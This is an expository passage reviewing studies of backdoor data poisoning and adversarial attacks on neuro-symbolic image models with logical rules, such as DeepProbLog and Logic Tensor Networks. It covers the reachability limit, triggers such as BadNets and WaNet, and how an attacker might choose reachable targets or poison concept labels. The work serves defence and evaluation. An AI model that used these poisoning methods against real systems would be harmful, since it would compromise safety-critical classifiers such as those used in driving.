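Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker targets one object and affects the rest of the scene graph only by accidentally damaging overlapping objects. They also give the system the correct location of every object. If a second patch made the tracks look like a road, the rule for trains would no longer apply, and a rule for buses might apply instead.

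Rules can also help a system reject an input without correcting it. Melacci and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that give several labels to one image and reject it if the labels contradict known facts. In the moustache example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would look suspicious. The rules helped detect adversarial examples, especially when the attacker did not know the rules.

The researchers also designed an adaptive attack that accounts for the rules. An attacker who wants a false "moustache" label can raise "male" to 0.9 as well, after which the rule holds with probability 0.91. Changing several labels at once may be harder than changing one, but an attacker who knows the rule can work out which combinations satisfy it.

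### Certificates for models with rules

To certify a rule-based system, the defender can first prove how far any allowed change to the input can move each concept's probability, then work out the effect on the answer. In the addition example, suppose the first digit's probability of being 3 cannot fall below 0.7, and the second digit's probability of being 5 cannot fall below 0.8. The probability that the sum is 8 is then at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This is more than half, so no other sum can be more probable, and no allowed change can alter the answer.

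The guarantee weakens as the number of concepts grows. For two three-digit numbers, a lower limit of 0.9 for each digit guarantees a probability of only 0.53 for the sum. With a lower limit of 0.85, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.38, which is too low to certify the answer by this argument. Corallo and colleagues mention a formal method by Manginas and colleagues for verifying probabilistic neuro-symbolic models against changes of limited size.

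In 2022, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues introduced CARE, a certified system that uses weighted logical rules to combine the predictions of several neural networks. Exact reasoning with many connected rules can take too long, so CARE uses another neural network to approximate it. As a result, the part that applies the rules also depends on learned weights.

Such certificates apply to a finished model and limited changes to its input, so they do not show that the model was trained honestly. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, a defender might obtain a certificate for an image that already contains the trigger. The certificate would correctly prove that small further changes cannot alter the model's answer, even though that answer is the attacker's target label.

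### When the other models are compromised too

All of these tests concern attacks that alter a model's input at run time, not attacks that poison its training data. Corallo and colleagues make the same point about two other neuro-symbolic defences, one for traffic signs and one for detecting events in streams of data.

KEMLP and LogicDef need some source of information that the attack leaves mostly intact. An image designed to fool one network at run time may have little effect on another with a different task, but an attacker who poisons the training data may be able to teach several networks to respond to the same trigger.

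Suppose an attacker adds a flower sticker to pictures of speed-limit signs and labels them as stop signs. If the developer labels the octagon detector's training data automatically, by marking every stop sign as an octagon, each false sign label also produces a false shape label. The main classifier and the octagon detector may then learn the same backdoor. Training the rules' weights on the poisoned data could worsen the problem, because the compromised models would appear to agree with the labels.

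An attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer through the auxiliary models alone, without compromising the main classifier. In the stop-sign example, suppose the camera captures a speed-limit sign and the main classifier correctly classifies it as not a stop sign. If a trigger makes the word reader output "STOP" and the shape detector output an octagon, the score is −1.2 + 2.0 + 0 = 0.8. The system then gives a stop sign a probability of 0.69, overriding the main classifier's correct answer.

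Training the models on separate data would make such a failure less likely, as would giving the auxiliary models different parts of the input. KEMLP's border detectors discard the middle of the sign, so a sticker there should have little effect on them if GrabCut finds the border correctly. A sticker on the border would remain in their input. GrabCut is not trained, so poisoning the training data cannot change it. However, the neural network that then decides whether the border is an octagon can still learn a backdoor.

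## What logical rules do to a backdoor

Corallo and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of backdoors in models with rules. They found that fixed rules can block a backdoor completely or do nothing against it, depending on which answer the attacker wants. In both cases, the neural network inside the model still learned to recognise the trigger.

### The experiment

For each task, the researchers trained two models with the same encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a compressed description. One was a DeepProbLog model, in which the network identified concepts and a program of logical rules computed the answer from them. The other was an ordinary network that predicted the answer directly. Both had the same inputs and training, so any large difference in attack success rate (ASR) should come from the rules.

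In three of the four tasks, the models also received a context, meaning trusted information that the attacker could not change.

| Task | What the network reads from the image | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A handwritten digit | A number from 0 to 9 | Their sum |
| Multiplication | A handwritten digit | A number from 0 to 9 | Their product |
| Clothing | A type of clothing | The type of a second item | The type shown in the image |
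| Driving | 21 facts about a street scene | None | Any combination of forward, stop, left and right |

In the clothing task, two items are compatible if they suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. The program considers only types that are compatible with the second item.

The attacker altered 10% of the training examples by adding a trigger to the image and changing the final answer. The attacker could not change the rules or the training procedure and did not know the model's design. The researchers used the BadNets patch, the WaNet distortion, the Refool reflection and FTrojan, which makes faint changes to an image's mid-frequency and high-frequency patterns. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

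Without poisoning, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. On addition, DeepProbLog scored 98.8% and the ordinary network 98.4%. On driving, they scored 84.8% and 85.2%.

### Reachability

Suppose the attacker wants the multiplication program to output 24. In the DeepProbLog model, the network's only input is the image, so a trigger can change how the network classifies the digit but cannot give it the context. If the network classifies every triggered image as an 8, the program outputs 24 only when the context is 3. Classifying the images as 3, 4 or 6 works no better, because each of those digits also gives 24 in only one context. If all ten contexts are equally common, the attack can succeed on at most 10% of inputs.

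Corallo and colleagues call this limit reachability. It is the largest share of inputs for which the rules let one fixed concept produce the attacker's target label. If K(z, c) is the program's answer for concept z and context c, then

reachability of t = largest value, over all concepts z, of (share of inputs whose context c gives K(z, c) = t)

For target 0, the best concept is the digit 0, which gives 100% reachability because 0 times any number is 0. For target 13, reachability is 0% because no two digits multiply to make 13, a prime number larger than 9. The next table compares reachability, assuming all contexts are equally common, with the ASR of the BadNets patch.

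| Target product | Digits that can produce it | Contexts in which one fixed digit works | Reachability | ASR, ordinary network | ASR, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All ten | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | One | 10% | 80.1% | 8.2% |
| 13 | None | None | 0% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 3, 4, 6 or 8 | One | 10% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| 81 | 9 | One | 10% | 80.1% | 7.3% |

The rules gave no protection against target 0 and complete protection against target 13. The results for WaNet and Refool were similar, with an ASR above 91% for target 0 and zero for target 13.

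The protection depends on the program as well as the target. In the addition task, the BadNets patch produced the answer 0 only 7.9% of the time. A digit read as 0 gives a sum of 0 only when the context is also 0, so reachability is 10%. Every other sum has the same limit, because each digit gives that sum in at most one context. The highest ASR against DeepProbLog in this task was 10.1%, whereas BadNets, WaNet and Refool all reached at least 84% against the ordinary network.

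The ordinary network's ASR of 59.9% for target 13 is an average over very different runs. The standard deviation is 48.9 percentage points, about what we would expect if the attack worked almost perfectly in three runs and failed in the other two. The figures near 80% similarly suggest one failed run in five. The researchers write that every attack on target 13 reached at least 84% against the ordinary network, which does not match their result for BadNets.

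A developer can calculate reachability before training, using only the rules and an estimate of how common each context is. But an attacker who knows the rules can do the same calculation and choose target 0. The developer should therefore look at the most reachable answer that would cause harm, because an average over all answers could make the system seem much safer than it is.

### When the rules allow the attacker's answer

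The attacker had more freedom in the clothing and driving tasks, because the clothing rules are less strict than arithmetic and the driving task has no trusted context. The next table shows the results for the BadNets patch, with reachability calculated from the contexts in the test data.

| Task and target | Reachability | ASR, ordinary network | ASR, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: bag | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
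| Clothing: trousers | 81.0% | 99.9% | 81.5% |
| Clothing: ankle boot | 56.6% | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving: forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving: stop | 100% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving: no action | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Driving: forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

A bag is compatible with every second item except another bag, because bags suit every season and no other type in the dataset belongs on the same part of the body. The trigger produced "bag" almost every time in the nine compatible contexts and never when the second item was a bag. It produced "T-shirt" almost every time with trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags, but never with the other six types.

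In the driving task, the network reads all 21 facts from the image carrying the trigger. Reachability is therefore 100% if any combination of those facts leads to the target, and 0% otherwise. Only "forward and stop" was impossible under the rules. Neither "forward and stop" nor "no action" appeared in the original data, but the model learned "no action" from the poisoned examples because the rules allowed it.

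An attacker who wants to cause a crash has little reason to choose "forward and stop". Making the car go forward when it should stop would be more useful, and the rules did not prevent this. One rule forbids driving forward when there is an obstacle, but the network also detects obstacles, so a trigger can make it miss one.

The digit tasks would have a similar weakness if the attacker controlled both numbers. DeepProbLog's original addition task uses two images, and a trigger on each could make the network read any pair of digits the attacker wanted. Corallo and colleagues used only one image to avoid choosing which image should contain the trigger. Their low ASRs in the digit tasks therefore depend on the second number being trustworthy.

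### Attacks that accept any wrong answer

Blocking one answer may not stop an untargeted attack. In these tests, the researchers changed each poisoned example's label to the next one in the list.

| Task | BadNets, ordinary network | BadNets, DeepProbLog | WaNet, ordinary network | WaNet, DeepProbLog | Refool, ordinary network | Refool, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
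| Multiplication | 79.8% | 51.6% | 83.3% | 0.6% | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 99.7% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Driving | 94.6% | 95.7% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The addition rule may even have helped the attacker. If the image shows a 5 and the context is 8, the correct answer is 13 and the poisoned label is 14. The network can produce 14 by reading the 5 as a 6. Reading the digit as one higher works in every context, except when the digit is 9, which has no next digit. The trained model's answers to triggered inputs were mostly one too high, as we would expect if it had learned this pattern.

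The same labelling works badly for multiplication. If the image shows a 3 and the context is 8, the poisoned label is 25, but no digit times 8 makes 25. Whenever the context is larger than 1, adding 1 to the correct product gives a number that is not a multiple of the context. Most of the poisoned examples therefore had labels the program could never output.

Corallo and colleagues attribute the low ASR for multiplication to the large number of possible answers, not to general robustness of DeepProbLog. The result probably also depends on the wrong labels they chose. Labels matching a consistent misreading of the digit might have worked much better, except when the context was 0, since the answer would then be 0 whatever digit the network read. The BadNets figure of 51.6% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

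The clothing rules reduced ASR by about 20 to 25 points. If a trigger makes the network favour an incompatible type, the program discards that type and chooses the most probable compatible one, which may be correct. In the driving task, the rules made almost no difference.

### The network still learns the trigger

Triggered images formed a separate group in the DeepProbLog encoder's internal representation even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. This group appeared at a lower poisoning rate than in the ordinary network, and it became tighter and more distinct as the rate increased.

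The ASR barely reflected this. As the poisoning rate increased from 1% to 10%, the ASR for target 0 in the addition task rose from 0.9% to 6.4% in the DeepProbLog model and from 0.9% to 99.8% in the ordinary network. The DeepProbLog network had learned the trigger, but the program turned most of its misreadings into answers the attacker did not want.

As with some repaired networks, a low ASR does not mean that these answers are correct. If the network classifies a triggered 7 as a 0 and the context is 5, the program outputs 5 instead of the correct sum, 12.

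The hidden trigger could also matter if someone reuses the network. In the addition task with target 0, the trigger produced the answer 0 in 96.6% of cases where the context was 0, so the network classified nearly all of those images as 0. If a developer combined this network with the multiplication program, the same trigger would probably produce 0 in almost every context. Reachability would rise from 10% to 100% without any change to the network.

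A separate group of triggered images may also help the defender. Defenders use activation clustering to look for this kind of separation, so they might find the poisoned examples even when the rules keep ASR low. Corallo and colleagues did not test this.

### Testing the limit

The proof that ASR cannot exceed reachability assumes that the trigger always makes the network read the same concept. The results for target 24 suggest that this is not always true. The trigger worked in 13.7% of cases when the context was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6 and 14.4% when it was 8. These contexts require the digits 8, 6, 4 and 3, so the network did not always read the trigger as the same digit. The published figures are aggregates, so the most common digit may have differed between training runs.

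A mixture of digits doesn't help the attacker if the image gives no information about the context. Each digit works in 10% of contexts, so any mixture works on 10% of inputs. The attacker can exceed this limit if the image and context are related. Suppose the context is 3 for every thickly written digit and 8 for every thinly written one, and the two are equally common. Any fixed digit gives 24 at most half the time, so reachability is 50%. But if the network classifies triggered thick digits as 8 and triggered thin ones as 3, the answer is always 24. An attacker who could see the context and choose between several triggers would also break the assumption that the image gives no information about the context.

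In the clothing task, the BadNets ASR for "bag" was 81.6%, slightly above the reported reachability of 81.2%. This is probably an effect of averaging, because reachability depends on which test inputs a model answers correctly before the trigger is added, and this varies between attacks and training runs. In the breakdown by context, the second item was a bag in 1,691 of 9,276 test inputs. "Bag" was possible in the other 81.8%, so the limit for those 9,276 inputs was above 81.6%.

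The average ASRs in the comparison with reachability are also hard to interpret, because they include FTrojan, which failed on both models in the digit tasks. For target 0 in multiplication, the average over four attacks was 76.6%. Without FTrojan, it would be 95.8%, much closer to the limit of 100%. For driving, the reported averages do not match the separate results. The four ASRs for "forward" average 84.6%, but the reported average is 68.4%.

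The researchers also seem to have counted successes incorrectly. Their definition of targeted ASR leaves out inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but the breakdown for target 0 in multiplication includes 1,033 inputs with a context of 0, whose correct answer is always 0. FTrojan's ASR for this target was 19.0% on both models, which is also the share of digit pairs whose product is 0. An attack with no effect would get this score if the count included inputs whose correct answer is 0.

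This hardly affects the largest differences, such as that between 99.9% for target 0 and zero for target 13, but it matters more for small figures. On the addition task, WaNet had an ASR of 1.0% for target 0, and 1% of digit pairs add up to 0, so the attack may not have worked at all.

### Rules that only add a penalty

DeepProbLog's program cannot output an answer that the rules forbid, whereas semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks use rules only to guide training. Four bachelor theses from Delft University of Technology tested these methods against backdoors in June 2025. The theses are small studies, so their results are weaker evidence than the repeated experiments on DeepProbLog.

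*Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025) used about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labels each. The attack added a small patch to 10% of the training images and labelled them "moustache". The rules included "moustache implies male", so a poisoned photograph of a woman would usually break a rule.

The next table shows how the results changed with the choice of rules and the weight of the semantic loss. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on present labels and the accuracy on absent labels, so guessing gives 50%.

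| Rules | Weight of semantic loss | ASR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.82% | About 77% |
| 48 rules that do not mention moustaches | 0.2 | 99.47% | About 77% |
| Only the 4 rules that mention moustaches | 0.2 | 99.89% | About 77% |
| The full set of 50 rules | 0.2 | 68.13% | About 77% |
| Only the 4 rules that mention moustaches | 2 | 41.91% | 73.09% |
| The full set of 50 rules | 2 | 9.40% | 63.15% |

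Rules that did not mention the target label gave no protection. The four relevant rules also failed at the lower weight, perhaps because the software sums the penalties without adjusting for the number of rules, so a short list has little influence on training. Increasing the weight reduced ASR, but the full set of rules reached an ASR of 9.40% only by losing about 14 points of balanced accuracy.

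The fall to 68.13% may be partly luck. Becerra Merodio used one random seed, and ASR was still going up and down when training ended. The headline result was also the lowest across nine triggers of different sizes and positions, where the highest was 78.23%. Becerra Merodio also chose the rules knowing that the target was "moustache". A real defender would need useful rules for every label that an attacker might choose.

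Hamar (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, tested semantic loss against WaNet on pictures of 20 kinds of animal with 45 possible attributes. The attacker wanted triggered images to receive the attributes of an imaginary flying animal with both hooves and flippers. Some of these attributes contradicted each other, which should have made the attack easier to resist with logical rules.

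The source of the rules made a large difference to ASR. One set came from pairs of attributes that often or rarely appeared together. Another contained about 500 rules, such as "an animal with flippers can swim", that held for nearly all the animals. ASR was high with both sets. Only a third set, of about 300 rules, clearly reduced it. Hamar produced this set by removing unreliable rules from the larger set and checking for contradictions by hand. Clean accuracy approached 90% with every set.

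More rules were therefore not always better. If only two animals in the data eat insects, one large and one small, an automatic method may learn both that insect eaters are large and that they are small. Even the best set of rules became less effective as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 20%. The thesis measures ASR by how many individual attributes match the target, so an attack on an image can count as partly successful. Its figures are therefore not comparable with the others here.

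### Logic Tensor Networks

In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) trained Logic Tensor Networks to add handwritten digits using only the correct sum as a label. The attacker wanted the network to read any digit with a white square on it as a 1. For example, the poisoned label for a 4 with the square and a 5 without it was 6.

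The table shows some of the results with 10% of the training data poisoned. In the two-digit task, the model added numbers such as 42 and 17.

| Task | White square | Images with a trigger | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit addition | 4×4, corner | First digit | 90% | 12% |
| One-digit addition | 6×6, corner | First digit | 98% | 93% |
| One-digit addition | 6×6, centre | First digit | 95% | 100% |
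| One-digit addition | 6×6, centre | Both digits | 95% | 0% |
| Two-digit addition | 4×4, centre | Both tens digits | 85% | 3% |
| Two-digit addition | 6×6, centre | Both tens digits | 95% | 97% |
| Two-digit addition | 6×6, corner | Both tens digits | 0.3% | 100% |

The rules did not protect consistently. Making the corner trigger slightly larger raised ASR from 12% to 93%, and whether the two-digit model worked at all depended on whether a 6×6 square was in the corner or the centre. An ASR of 100% is of little use to an attacker if accuracy is 0.3%. Guranda used one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

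Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, used the same kind of model for addition and for finding the remainder when one digit is divided by another. On the remainder task, clean-label attacks reached an ASR of at most about 15%, which rose to about 75% when the attacker also changed the labels. The thesis is inconsistent about how much the attack with changed labels lowered clean accuracy.

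The low ASR for clean-label attacks is weak evidence that the rules helped, because such attacks are often hard to carry out against ordinary networks too, as Turner and colleagues found. The much higher ASR with changed labels shows that the rules alone did not stop the network from learning a backdoor.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

When Guranda put a trigger on both digits, the reported ASR was 0%, but the attack had partly worked. The poisoned sum was 2, and in one experiment the model gave this answer for 45% of triggered pairs. These answers counted as failures because the model had not classified both digits as 1. A network can also reach 2 by classifying one digit as 0 and the other as 2, and training on the sum alone does not distinguish between these cases.

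This resembles a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets the right answers from the wrong concepts. *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Langeveld, 2025), another Delft bachelor thesis, gives the example of a model that adds a 4 and a 1 but reads them in the wrong order. The sum is still 5, so the mistake does not affect the answer.

Other tasks allow more serious shortcuts. Suppose a model only has to decide whether a digit is odd or even. It could read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 2 and always answer correctly. If a developer then used the same network for addition, it would add 7 and 8 and get 3.

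Reasoning shortcuts can arise without an attacker. They matter for backdoors because a network can answer clean inputs correctly without having learned the intended concepts, so a developer who examines the network's concepts to investigate a suspicious answer may be misled. A small clean set labelled with concepts as well as final answers would let the developer check the concepts directly.

In a thesis, Langeveld tested whether the BadNets patch made shortcuts more likely in DeepProbLog models that added digits or decided whether a digit was odd or even. Langeveld calculated an upper limit on the risk of shortcuts from the model's accuracy, the amount of data and how many concepts fit each answer. The attack generally raised this limit, and the limit did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

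The thesis suggests that a defender could use this measure to detect a backdoor. That would be difficult in practice, because adjusting the training settings of a clean model could also raise the upper limit. The limit can also rise without the model learning any more shortcuts.

### Poisoned concept labels

Labelling some of the concepts in the training data should make shortcuts less likely, but it also gives an attacker more labels to poison. In the DeepProbLog tests, the attacker could change only the final answer. An attacker who could also change the concept labels might make them agree with the false answer, so that a poisoned example broke no rules. The network would then learn the wrong concept from the concept labels instead of inferring it from the answer.

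Corallo and colleagues leave this attack to future work and do not test a defence against it. They suggest that researchers may need defences designed for the stage at which the network learns its concepts. Existing methods for finding poisoned data might work there, since they could examine the images under each concept label as they do those in ordinary classes. A developer could also have different people label the concepts and the final answers, so that one dishonest supplier could not make both agree.

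Poisoned concept labels would not change which answers the rules allow. They might raise ASR closer to the limit, for example from 8.2% to 10% for target 1 in multiplication, but the program still could not output 13. The danger would be greater in a task such as driving, where the rules allow nearly every answer an attacker is likely to want.

The researchers also suggest adding more trusted context to such tasks, which would reduce the number of answers a trigger can produce. Suppose a car's program takes the speed limit from both a road sign and a trusted map, and uses the lower of the two. A sticker that makes the network misread the sign could then make the car drive too slowly, but not above the map's limit.
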